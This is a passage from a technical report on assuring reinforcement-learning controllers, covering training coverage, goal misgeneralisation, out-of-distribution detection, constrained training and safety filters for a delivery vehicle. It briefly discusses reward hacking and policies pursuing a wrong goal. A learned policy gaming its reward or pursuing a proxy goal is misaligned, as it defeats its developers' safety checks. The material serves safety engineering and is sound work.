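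Developers should measure safety separately from the reward, both during and after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task measures, and Imrie and colleagues already record collisions and unsafe steps for every practice run. If the return keeps rising while one of those measures gets worse, developers should suspect reward hacking and inspect the trajectories. They should also check the measures themselves. Li and colleagues describe an analysis of failed robot runs, about a quarter of which involved a success test that contradicted the instructions or required something the instructions did not mention.

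## Arguing that the training environment covers the operating conditions

A policy can learn only about situations that come up in training, even if its reward is well designed. The delivery vehicle failed two of its requirements when it started close to the obstacle, possibly because it had rarely been there in training. An assurance argument therefore needs a claim about coverage, which is how far training included the conditions the policy will meet in service. When a policy generates its own training data by acting, there are several kinds of coverage, and a training plan can do well on one but badly on another.

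### Settings, states and actions

Before a run begins, developers fix the environment settings, such as object positions, floor friction and sensor noise. They can list these in advance and plan practice runs for each. The states that follow depend on how the vehicle drives, so developers can count them only after the run. Coverage of state-action pairs is a stricter requirement, because the policy must have tried different actions in the same kind of state. If the vehicle always drove straight on when the obstacle was half a metre ahead, its records would contain many such states but no evidence of what would have happened if it had turned.

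| Coverage of | What to count | Possible gap for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Environment settings | Practice runs in each part of the operating domain | Few runs start beside the obstacle |
| States | Time steps in each kind of situation | The policy soon learns to keep its distance and stops collecting close-range data |
| State-action pairs | Actions tried in each kind of situation | Near the obstacle, the vehicle has only ever turned left |

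The team has to group states before counting them. Even if each of the 48 range readings could only be high or low, there would be about 281 trillion combinations, and the first round of training has at most 250,000 time steps. Grouping states by a few features that matter for safety is more practical. Suppose the team uses the distance and direction of the obstacle, the distance to the nearest unsafe zone and the distance to the goal, with ten levels each. That makes 10,000 kinds of situation, each visited at most 25 times on average. Dividing each wheel's velocity into five bands gives 25 possible actions, so the average drops to at most one visit per combination of situation and action. Most of those visits will come from ordinary driving, so many combinations will have none.

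Some of the empty combinations don't matter, because the finished policy never gets into them. A simple measure that allows for this is

$$\mathrm{cov}(\pi) = \sum_{c} d_\pi(c)\,\mathbf{1}[N(c) \geq m]$$

where $d_\pi(c)$ is the share of time that the frozen policy spends in situation $c$, $N(c)$ is the number of training steps spent there, and $m$ is the least amount of practice the team will accept. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 99% sounds good, but it leaves 2.5 steps of a 250-step mission in situations with too little practice, and those could be the steps just before a collision. It would be sensible to report the score separately for situations near a hazard.

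The theory of learning from recorded data uses a harsher measure, the concentrability coefficient:

$$\max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the training data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes that action there. If the policy spends 4% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.5% of the data, the coefficient is at least 8. If the policy takes an action that the data never contain in that state, the coefficient is infinite.

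Good coverage does not prove that the policy learned from it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector to separate three possible causes of failure. The detector may miss a Chinese sign because it is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. It may miss a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, because the training images include too few examples. It may also miss a sign because of how its developers set up the training. More practice beside the obstacle would help the delivery vehicle if it had practised there too rarely, but if it keeps failing in layouts it has practised hundreds of times, the developers should look at the reward, the network or the algorithm.

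### The four data properties as claims about a simulator

AMLAS-RL keeps the four data properties of AMLAS. The second column of the table below gives Imrie and colleagues' examples from supervised learning, and the others suggest what each property could require of a real delivery vehicle.

| Property | Supervised example | Claim for the vehicle | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images come from the camera model used in service | Simulated range readings match those of the real sensors | Readings from both at the same positions |
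| Accuracy | Three experts check each skin-lesion label | The simulated vehicle moves as the real one would | The same wheel commands run on both |
| Completeness | Security-camera images include day and night | Settings and visited states span the operating domain | Counts for each part of the domain |
| Balance | Weather data have similar numbers of samples for each month | Practice includes enough rare and dangerous situations to learn from | Counts for those situations |

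The training environment's relevance to the operating conditions could be difficult to show. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page explains that each simulated range sensor detects one class of object and ignores all others, so the goal sensors cannot confuse the goal with an obstacle. A real range finder measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. The physical vehicle would need another component to recognise unsafe zones, and the safety case would have to cover that component's mistakes too.

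The accuracy claim has to connect the simulator to the safety requirements. It could read: "For all settings in the operating domain and all actions the policy is likely to take, the simulated vehicle responds similarly enough to the real one that a policy meeting its requirements in simulation by a stated margin also meets them in service." The vehicle exceeded its 60% success requirement by only 0.8 percentage points in general verification, which leaves almost no room for simulator error.

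Completeness and balance can conflict. Uniform random placement can produce every permitted layout, which is good for completeness. But rare layouts stay rare, and the policy may get too little training in them.

### How the reward affects the data

Imrie and colleagues leave open the problem that the reward influences which states the policy explores. If the developers raise the collision penalty, the policy soon learns to stay well away from the obstacle, and later practice runs contain few close-range states. The critic network's estimates for those states then depend on a small amount of early data, most of it from a policy that still drove badly. The higher penalty, though meant to make the vehicle safer, could therefore leave it less prepared for starting close to the obstacle.

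The learning algorithm can make this worse. DDPG, which the vehicle's developers chose, usually explores by adding random noise to the actor network's output, so it mostly tries actions similar to those it already prefers. It also learns from a limited store of past steps and normally discards the oldest when the store is full. A visit to a dangerous state early in training may therefore count towards coverage but have little influence on the final policy.

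Developers can reduce the reward's influence on the data by choosing the starting states, since a simulator lets them place the vehicle anywhere. In the training plan, they could set a minimum number of visits for each hazardous situation, then check the log against those targets after training. If a count is too low, adding starts in that situation is a better first remedy than changing the reward, which could alter every other count. The reward still has some influence, because the developers choose only the first state of a run and the policy's actions affect the rest.

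### How often the vehicle practised close starts

The targeted tests started the vehicle between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. That ring has an area of 0.157 square metres. In an arena of 3 by 3 metres, the share of random starts that fall inside it is about

$$\frac{\pi\,(0.3^2 - 0.2^2)}{3 \times 3} = \frac{0.157}{9} \approx 1.7\%$$

or roughly 9 of the 500 initial training episodes. The true figure is nearer 8, because part of the ring lies outside the arena when the obstacle is near an edge.

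Imrie and colleagues do not give the arena's size, but their description closely matches a standard Safety-Gymnasium task. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page describes a level with eight unsafe zones, one vase and 48 range readings, where objects appear at random in a square with sides of 3 units. Imrie and colleagues also call the obstacle a vase in their table of verification results. The assumed size is therefore probably right, unless they changed the default.

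However, training may have included no close starts. When Safety-Gymnasium places objects at random, it keeps a minimum distance, called a keepout, around each one. Its *BaseAgent* page gives a default of 0.4 metres for the vehicle. With that setting, no practice run could start inside the ring, and the verification team would have had to override the default to run its targeted tests. The published paper does not give the keepout used in training. An assessor could settle this by checking the starting positions in the training log.

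The same calculation helps explain why the developers' own tests did not reveal the problem. Their 1,000 missions would have included at most about 17 close starts. Even if the vehicle had failed all of them, the overall success rate would have fallen by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

A lack of practice near the obstacle is a plausible reason for the poor results, but the evidence for it is weak. A vehicle that hits the obstacle has to cross the ring first, so training included some close-range states even if no run started there. The small drop in the success rate could also be due to chance, and a lack of practice doesn't obviously explain the extra time in unsafe zones. The developers could test the explanation by training several policies with additional starts near the obstacle and several without, using the same number of episodes for each.

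### Choosing what the policy practises

Random placement is a simple form of domain randomisation, in which developers draw new environment settings for each practice run. They can randomise physical properties as well as layouts, so that the policy must cope with a range of floors, motors and sensors instead of one exact simulation. The vehicle's published training plan randomises only the positions of objects. The delivery drone improved after its developers added wind to training, which suggests that a wider range of settings can help, at least for the conditions added.

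Randomisation covers individual settings much better than combinations of them. Suppose a vehicle is in danger only when the floor is among the slipperiest 10%, the sensor noise among the worst 10% and the motor response among the slowest 10%. If the three vary independently, the combination occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, so 500 training runs have about a 61% chance of never including it.

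The most direct remedy for a rare situation the team already knows about is to sample it deliberately. Starting 20% of the vehicle's 500 episodes inside the ring would give 100 close starts. Uniform placement would need about 5,700 episodes to produce as many, assuming the keepout allowed close starts at all. Deliberate sampling would leave only 400 episodes for everything else, so the developers should check that performance on ordinary missions has not dropped. The hazard analysis is the obvious place to look for situations to add.

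A curriculum changes the settings as training proceeds. Developers can write one by hand, for example by starting with few unsafe zones and gradually adding more. They can also use an algorithm that looks for settings where the policy has the most to gain. One such approach uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a setting and the return the policy actually earns. Let $\theta$ be a setting, $J_\theta(\pi)$ the policy's expected return in it, and $\pi^*_\theta$ the best policy for it. The two approaches then have different objectives:

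$$\text{Domain randomisation:}\quad \max_\pi\; E_\theta[J_\theta(\pi)]$$

$$\text{Minimax regret:}\quad \min_\pi\; \max_\theta\; [J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - J_\theta(\pi)]$$

Suppose a delivery scores 1 and a failure 0, and a policy succeeds everywhere except on the 1.7% of missions with close starts. Its average score is 0.983, so fixing the problem would raise the average by at most 0.017. If a successful route exists from those starts, the policy's worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible. Layouts with no route to the goal have zero regret because even the best policy fails there, so reducing regret doesn't require training on them. In practice, nobody knows the best return for every layout, so training relies on estimates.

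### When a capable policy pursues the wrong goal

Even thorough training can leave it unclear which goal a policy has learned. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy stays capable in new conditions but pursues a feature that only accompanied the goal in training. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to play a platform game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the policy still ran skilfully to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin.

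This failure differs from reward hacking because the reward function correctly rewarded collecting the coin. In training, running to the end and collecting the coin happened together, so a policy that pursued either one earned the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes two ways the problem can arise: the training environment is not diverse enough, or some feature coincides with the goal in training but not in operation.

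Random placement breaks many of these links for the delivery vehicle, but the placement rules can create others. Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* page sets keepouts of 0.305 metres for the goal and 0.18 metres for an unsafe zone, so their centres are always at least 0.485 metres apart and the goal always sits in a fairly clear patch. In principle, a policy could learn to head for clear patches and then miss a real delivery point with an unsafe zone beside it. This is unlikely for a vehicle with a separate ring of goal sensors, but the verification team could easily check for it by placing zones next to the goal.

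It matters whether a failure comes from a lack of skill or from the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures that usually help a policy cope with new conditions may not reduce goal misgeneralisation and could make it worse. For example, better steering will make a vehicle with the wrong destination reach it more reliably. The test log should therefore record each failure and where the vehicle went.

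Langosco and colleagues found that more diverse training can reduce goal misgeneralisation, because the policy can learn to distinguish the reward from features that usually accompany it. Randomisation may not be enough if the situations that separate the two are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training comes close to the best average return, but not when it comes close to the lowest worst-case regret. In experiments on simple grid worlds, domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods resisted it better, although they did not always find the minimax-regret policy. These results support regret-based training for layouts that are rare but known. Such training does not protect against conditions that the simulator cannot produce, and grid worlds are much simpler than the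 conditions in which a physical vehicle operates.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions in service

No training plan covers everything, so a safety case also needs to address what happens when the policy receives inputs unlike those in training. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) includes the objective that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". An earlier version mentioned training, test and verification data, and the club changed the wording to suit reinforcement learning. A policy does not tolerate unfamiliar inputs by itself, because it outputs an action for any input.

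Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag conditions that differ from those in training. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to connect it to the safety of learned policies. The paper proposes that a team define the operating domain, work out what form unknown conditions could take, design a detector for them, choose an alarm threshold and provide a fallback controller. It also points out that unfamiliar conditions are not necessarily dangerous. In its experiments, harmless and potentially unsafe changes were hard to tell apart, and standard evaluations could be misleading depending on how the evaluators defined "unknown".

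More recent results show which changes are easy to detect. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs, then tested it on 20 runs of each of nine kinds of anomaly. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that an abnormal step gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows six of the nine anomalies. The delays are averages in time steps, and a delay of 334 means the detector never raised an alarm.

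| Anomaly | Highest AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector (its AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.999) |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 45 | 32 (0.889) |
| Changed dynamics | 0.927 | 297 | 27 (0.899) |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | 0.869 | 326 | 81 (0.799) |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 323 | 73 (0.533) |
| Dynamics changed only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 | 146 (0.470) |

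The detectors detected sensor noise almost at once but were much worse at detecting changes in how the craft responded to commands. This is a concern for policies trained in simulation, where errors in the dynamics are among the main faults a detector would need to catch. The detector with the highest average AUROC was also the slowest on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was its highest score on a set of normal steps.

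A lower threshold would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. To catch 95% of abnormal steps under the changed dynamics, that detector would also have flagged 17% of normal steps. At that rate, the delivery vehicle would have more than 40 false alarms in a normal 250-step mission. When the change in dynamics was much smaller, the share of normal steps flagged rose to about 70%.

Mittag and colleagues also give an example of the misleading evaluations that Haider and colleagues warned about. One detector appeared to do well until they compared abnormal steps with normal steps from the same point in a run. Its AUROC then averaged 0.539, because it had mostly been detecting how late in the run each step came. The benchmark measures whether a detector detects a change but not whether the change endangers the landing, so it is still difficult to separate harmless from dangerous conditions.

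In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) argue that exploration visits rare states too seldom to guarantee what a policy will do there. They estimate how states should follow one another and use these estimates to detect unfamiliar conditions at a confidence level chosen in advance. This could strengthen the safety case's claim about detection, but the team making the case would still need to show that the alarm comes early enough for a fallback to work.

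A safety case should state which changes the system's detector can find and how quickly. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked three practitioners whether their systems could detect unfamiliar or adversarial conditions. One relied partly on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, allowing for how the inputs normally vary together. Another had no complete answer but assumed that some anomaly detection would already be on board. The third described an algorithm for detecting an adversary. In the spacecraft benchmark, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.649 but did much better on a stuck actuator, a difference that a plain "yes" to the question would hide.

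## Keeping exploration and operation safe with constraints and overrides

An alarm about unfamiliar conditions helps only if something safe can take over from the policy, during exploration as well as operation. Developers can choose where exploration happens, train the policy to stay within limits, and add a safety filter that replaces dangerous commands.

### Where the trial and error happens

The delivery vehicle's developers planned 500 practice episodes in a simulator. At the 5.4% crash rate from general verification, those episodes would include 27 collisions, and an untrained policy probably crashes more often. The collisions would be harmless in a simulator but not on a real vehicle.

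Moving the exploration elsewhere changes which claims the safety argument needs:

| Where the policy learns | Claim no longer needed | Claim added |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | Exploration is safe for people and equipment | The simulator is accurate enough for its results to apply to the real system |
| Recorded data | New exploration is safe | The records cover the situations and actions the policy will need |
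| Supervised hardware | A simulator reproduces the machine's physics | Physical limits, supervisors and resets keep every practice run acceptably safe |
| Service | Training conditions match those in service | Every version of the policy is safe enough to use while it is still learning |

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explicitly consider only the safety of the finished policy. They assume that violations during training happen in a simulator or another controlled setting.

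Training on recorded data avoids new accidents, but the recordings may contain few dangerous situations because operators try to stay out of them. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task, penalising it for leaving the range of the recordings. They then used this policy as a safe starting point for further learning, so recorded data can be the first stage of training rather than all of it.

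On supervised hardware, the protection can be simple. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules to keep a robot safe while it learns. A rule such as "stay inside this box" is easy to check, though a fast-moving arm may need to start braking well before it reaches the edge.

Training a controller while it is in service is the hardest to justify, because it exposes the public or the plant to every mistake. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world because people's behaviour around AI systems is hard to simulate. However, the policies for InnoCube and the Fadhili gas plant were trained in simulators.

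### Training with a separate cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives safety its own score. It adds a cost function and a limit $d$ to the usual model, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \leq d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost. For the vehicle, one cost could count time steps in unsafe zones, with a limit of 20, and another could count collisions, with a limit of 0.1 per mission.

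Tomilin and colleagues define the limit as one the policy must meet from every starting state, while Wendl and colleagues apply it to the average over starting states. The delivery vehicle's average exposure was within the limit from random starts but not from starts near the obstacle, so it meets only the second definition.

The most common way to solve the problem is to put a price on cost. The price, $\lambda$, is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it turns the two scores into one:

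$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,[J_c(\pi) - d]$$

Training then alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs separately.
2. Estimate the average cost per run, $\hat{J}_c$.
3. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
4. Change the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta[\hat{J}_c - d])$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
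5. Repeat with the new policy and price.

Suppose the penalty starts at 0.1 points per unsafe step, as in the vehicle's reward, $\eta$ is 0.005, and the limit is 20 unsafe steps. An average of 30 unsafe steps raises the penalty to 0.15, and an average of 24 in the next round raises it to 0.17. If the policy then averages 18, the penalty falls to 0.16. Developers choose the limit, which has a physical meaning, and training finds the penalty, which they would otherwise have to guess.

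PPO-Lagrangian is a widely used version. It learns one value function for reward and another for cost, then combines the two estimates when it updates the policy (*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, 2026).

An adjustable penalty seems to work better than a fixed one, at least for the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues compared algorithms on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO, which ignores costs, ended training with an average cost under the limit in 12% of the 24 cases. Subtracting costs from its reward, as the vehicle's developers did, raised this to 50%, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty during training, reached 96%. However, PPO-Lagrangian was often too cautious to earn high rewards.

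One of the algorithms gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input, much like the 49th input suggested earlier for the vehicle. This algorithm met the limit in only 25% of cases. A policy given this information may not learn to use it.

### Violations during training and in single runs

The penalty for exceeding the limit increases only after the policy has exceeded it, so the method learns from the violations it is supposed to prevent. A guarantee about the final policy therefore does not cover the thousands of earlier versions used during training.

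Tomilin and colleagues tracked four algorithms during training on a task where a simulated humanoid must move forward without speeding. Three of the four exceeded the cost limit during training, though all four met it at the end. P3O's excess, averaged over training, was larger than the limit itself. P3O also had the best final results of the eight algorithms they compared, earning the highest reward within the limit in eight of the 24 cases. It could therefore be a sensible choice for training in a simulator but a bad one for training on a real robot.

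*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports how often PPO training violated the safety constraint on three simulated driving tasks. It compares the plain update of the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint penalty, with two updates that use control engineering methods to reduce overshooting. PID control reacts to the size, duration and trend of an error, while ADRC (active disturbance rejection control) also estimates and cancels disturbances.

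| Task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |

ADRC did best on all three tasks, but it still broke the limit about half the time on two of them. The results varied, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a set of simulated tasks for measuring whether policies respect limits while they train. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits constrained policy optimisation with keeping training safe, because each update can overshoot the limit by only a small amount. But in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), that method took about 1.5 million steps to meet the limit on Safety Gym tasks. At 250 steps per delivery, that would be 6,000 deliveries. The bound on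 overshoot applies to updates that start from a policy already within the limit, and an untrained network usually isn't.

Even after training, a limit on expected cost allows individual runs to far exceed it. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* tested six PPO-Lagrangian policies on a simulated car task, for 200 runs each. About 21% of runs exceeded the limit, and most of those (13% of all runs) exceeded it more than fourfold.

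Setting the limit to zero solves this in principle. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means that violations have zero probability. Wagner and colleagues argue that zero is the right limit when any violation would be catastrophic, and that a positive limit suits wear or energy use better. They prove that an idealised form of their algorithm reaches zero cost in problems with finitely many states, if some policy can achieve it. The practical version relies on approximations, so the proof does not cover it.

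### A shield built from a safety game

A safety filter can prevent violations from the first practice run because it does not depend on what the policy has learned so far. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build one by treating safety as a game against the environment. Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds.

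The construction has four steps:

1. Write the safety rules as a state machine that detects any violation.
2. Write a coarse model, called an abstraction, of everything the tank might do after each action.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what the tank does and the controller sets the valve. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Find every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

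The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these safe states. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve were closed for three seconds. The shield intervenes well before the level becomes unsafe and otherwise leaves the policy free to save energy.

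A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Imrie and colleagues suggest the second arrangement, called post-shielding, for the delivery vehicle. In a simulated driving task, Alshiekh and colleagues' shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The guarantee holds only if the real system behaves as the abstraction allows. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank. The shield would not protect against this, because its construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller. A shield for the delivery vehicle would also need to group the vehicle's continuous sensor readings into a manageable number of situations without hiding a dangerous one.

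### A barrier filter for braking

Continuous commands such as acceleration suit a filter that makes the smallest correction needed. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write it as an optimisation problem that the filter solves at every step:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u_{\text{NN}} - u \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(s,u) \geq 0 \text{ for every } i$$

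Here $u_{\text{NN}}$ is the command that the neural network proposes, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the one the machine receives. Each barrier constraint $BC_i$ stops the system from leaving a set of safe states. The function that defines this set is often called a control barrier function.

Take a vehicle heading straight for an obstacle, with acceleration as its command. Let $x$ be the gap in metres, $v$ the speed and $b$ the strongest available braking. The vehicle needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop and must stay at least 0.1 metres away, so its spare distance is

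$$h = x - 0.1 - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A simple barrier constraint is $\dot{h} + \alpha h \geq 0$, where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the spare distance changes. It lets $h$ shrink quickly when there is plenty of room and not at all when there is none. For an acceleration $a$, the rate is $\dot{h} = -v - va/b$, so the constraint becomes

$$a \leq -b + \frac{\alpha b h}{v}$$

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s².

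| Gap to obstacle | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 m | 4.0 m | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 3.1 m | 2.0 m | 0.0 m/s² | 0.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.4 m | −1.6 m/s² | −1.6 m/s² |
| 1.1 m | 0.0 m | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |

$h$ must include the braking distance because a filter that checked only the gap would detect no violation at 0.2 metres, when the vehicle could no longer stop. With the braking distance included, full braking satisfies the constraint whenever $h$ is not negative, so the optimisation problem has a solution.

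A wrong value for $b$ can make the filter fail. In the last row, the vehicle has exactly enough room to stop. If a wet floor halved its braking to 1 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second despite braking fully. Sensing errors can also make the filter fail. At this speed, a reading that is a tenth of a second old overstates the gap by 0.2 metres, twice the safety margin.

### Switching to a backup controller

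The third design leaves the policy's commands unchanged until the last safe moment, then switches to a simpler backup controller. Before each step, the filter predicts what state the proposed command would lead to and whether the backup could keep the system safe from there. Engineers can work out the safe states in advance, or the filter can simulate the backup each time. For a pendulum that must stay within one radian of upright, Hamilton and colleagues' filter simulated up to 100 steps of the backup before accepting a command.

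Full braking can serve as the backup for the same vehicle. Suppose the gap is 1.5 metres and the filter checks every tenth of a second. A command to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one step would leave a gap of about 1.30 metres and a speed of 2.1 metres per second. Stopping from there takes 1.10 metres, so this filter accepts the command, although the barrier filter would have commanded hard braking. At the next step, the same command would leave a gap of 1.08 metres, but the vehicle would need 1.21 metres to stop. The filter rejects the command and brakes fully, and the vehicle stops about 0.19 metres from the obstacle.

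Intervening late gives the policy more freedom to explore, which may be why Hamilton and colleagues found that switching to a backup controller based on a precomputed safe set worked best for training. It also makes the vehicle stop more harshly, which could matter if it carries fragile goods.

The three designs rest on different assumptions:

| Filter | Plant model | Sensing | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
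| Shield from a safety game | The abstraction includes everything the plant can do | Sensors place the system in the right group of states | Every safe state has at least one safe action |
| Barrier filter | The equations of motion and limits such as braking strength are right | Position and speed are accurate and recent | None separately, but a permitted command must always exist |
| Switch to a backup | Predictions of the next step and of the backup's behaviour are right | The starting point for each prediction is accurate | Engineers have verified the backup from every state where it may take over |

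Filters protect only against the hazards their rules cover. In the delivery vehicle's general verification tests, a perfect collision filter would have prevented the 5.4% of missions that ended in a crash, but not the 33.8% that ran out of energy. It could have caused more missions to run out of energy if the vehicle stopped safely in front of an obstacle and never found a way round.

### Policies that depend on their filter

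Training with a filter on protects the machine but can keep the policy from learning from its mistakes. If the policy proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the policy still receives the reward for progress. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, the best policy can then include unsafe proposals. A penalty for triggering the filter discourages these proposals but doesn't guarantee that they disappear, so the filter has to stay on after training.

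Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, with ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested them with the filter on and off. The table gives success rates for PPO policies trained with a filter that simulated the backup. In the docking tasks, a small spacecraft had to approach another slowly enough to dock.

| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter | Success with filter | Success without filter |
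|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence on the filter also varied between seeds. The docking penalty was 0.001 points per intervention, and a run lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a policy could trigger the filter at every step and lose at most the one point it earned for docking. A larger penalty might have worked better, but Hamilton and colleagues left that to future work.

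*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a policy's dependence on its filter is not a problem if the filter also runs in service. That is reasonable as long as the filter works. Suppose the filter fails on one mission in 1,000. Using the 8% failure rate from docking tests with the filter on, an analyst might expect 8 missions in 100,000 to have both a failed filter and a failed docking. Using the 66% failure rate for the policy alone gives 66. Developers should therefore test the policy with and without the filter, in a simulator if necessary, before treating the two as separate protections.

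Leaving the filter out of training also has drawbacks. In *FAITH* (2026), policies that did not train through the filter earned less reward and were slightly less safe when they later had to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. If an operator later tightens the filter, for instance to allow for wet floors, the policy and filter need to be tested together again, even though the policy's weights have not changed.

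Safety filters can slow learning, particularly in the early stages, as *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes of an existing method. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filters need not limit the performance a policy eventually reaches, but the proof does not cover how long the policy takes to reach it.

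Published comparisons between safe-learning methods should be read with some caution. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to repeat such comparisons, they found that in some of them the safe method had easier starting conditions or more tuning. Almost all of the reported improvements disappeared once they corrected for this.

### Learning on real machines

Some of the most direct hardware evidence comes from Wendl and colleagues, who let a small remote-controlled race car learn on a real track. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while its controller ran 60 times a second. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator and falls back on it whenever exploration might use up too much of the safety budget. It lets the new policy act only if

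$$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come} < d$$

The estimate assumes that the car takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. It adds a penalty where the learned model of the car is uncertain, and the published rule also discounts later costs.

The delivery vehicle could use an undiscounted version for its exposure limit of 20 steps. If it had already spent 12 steps in unsafe zones and was estimated to spend 6 more, the total would be 18 and the new policy could continue. If the estimate were 9, the total would be 21 and the cautious policy would take over.

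SOOPER also discourages needless reliance on the fallback policy. When training in its learned model, it ends each simulated run at the point where the cautious fallback would take over, and credits the new policy with the reward the fallback would be expected to earn from there. Training therefore favours safe routes that earn more than the fallback would.

Across five training runs, the car's average reward roughly doubled and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that learning on hardware can stay within a limit from the start. But the limit applies to expected cost, so an occasional run can still exceed it. The proof also assumes that the cautious policy is safe on the real car and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Wendl and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from disagreement between several neural networks, which worked well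 here but does not provide the same guarantee.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also reports safe learning on robot hardware. Its method plans with a set of possible models of the robot and requires the constraints to hold in all of them. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on ATACOM, a method that restricts a robot's movements to directions that respect its constraints. Researchers had already used ATACOM to fine-tune policies for a real air-hockey robot.

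Some recent filters are learned. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses one network to judge whether an action is safe and another as the fallback policy. This helps when nobody can write down the equations of motion, but the safety argument then needs evidence about three networks, including the controller, instead of one. InnoCube's fixed limits on wheel speed and torque are much easier to check.

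### Monitoring in service

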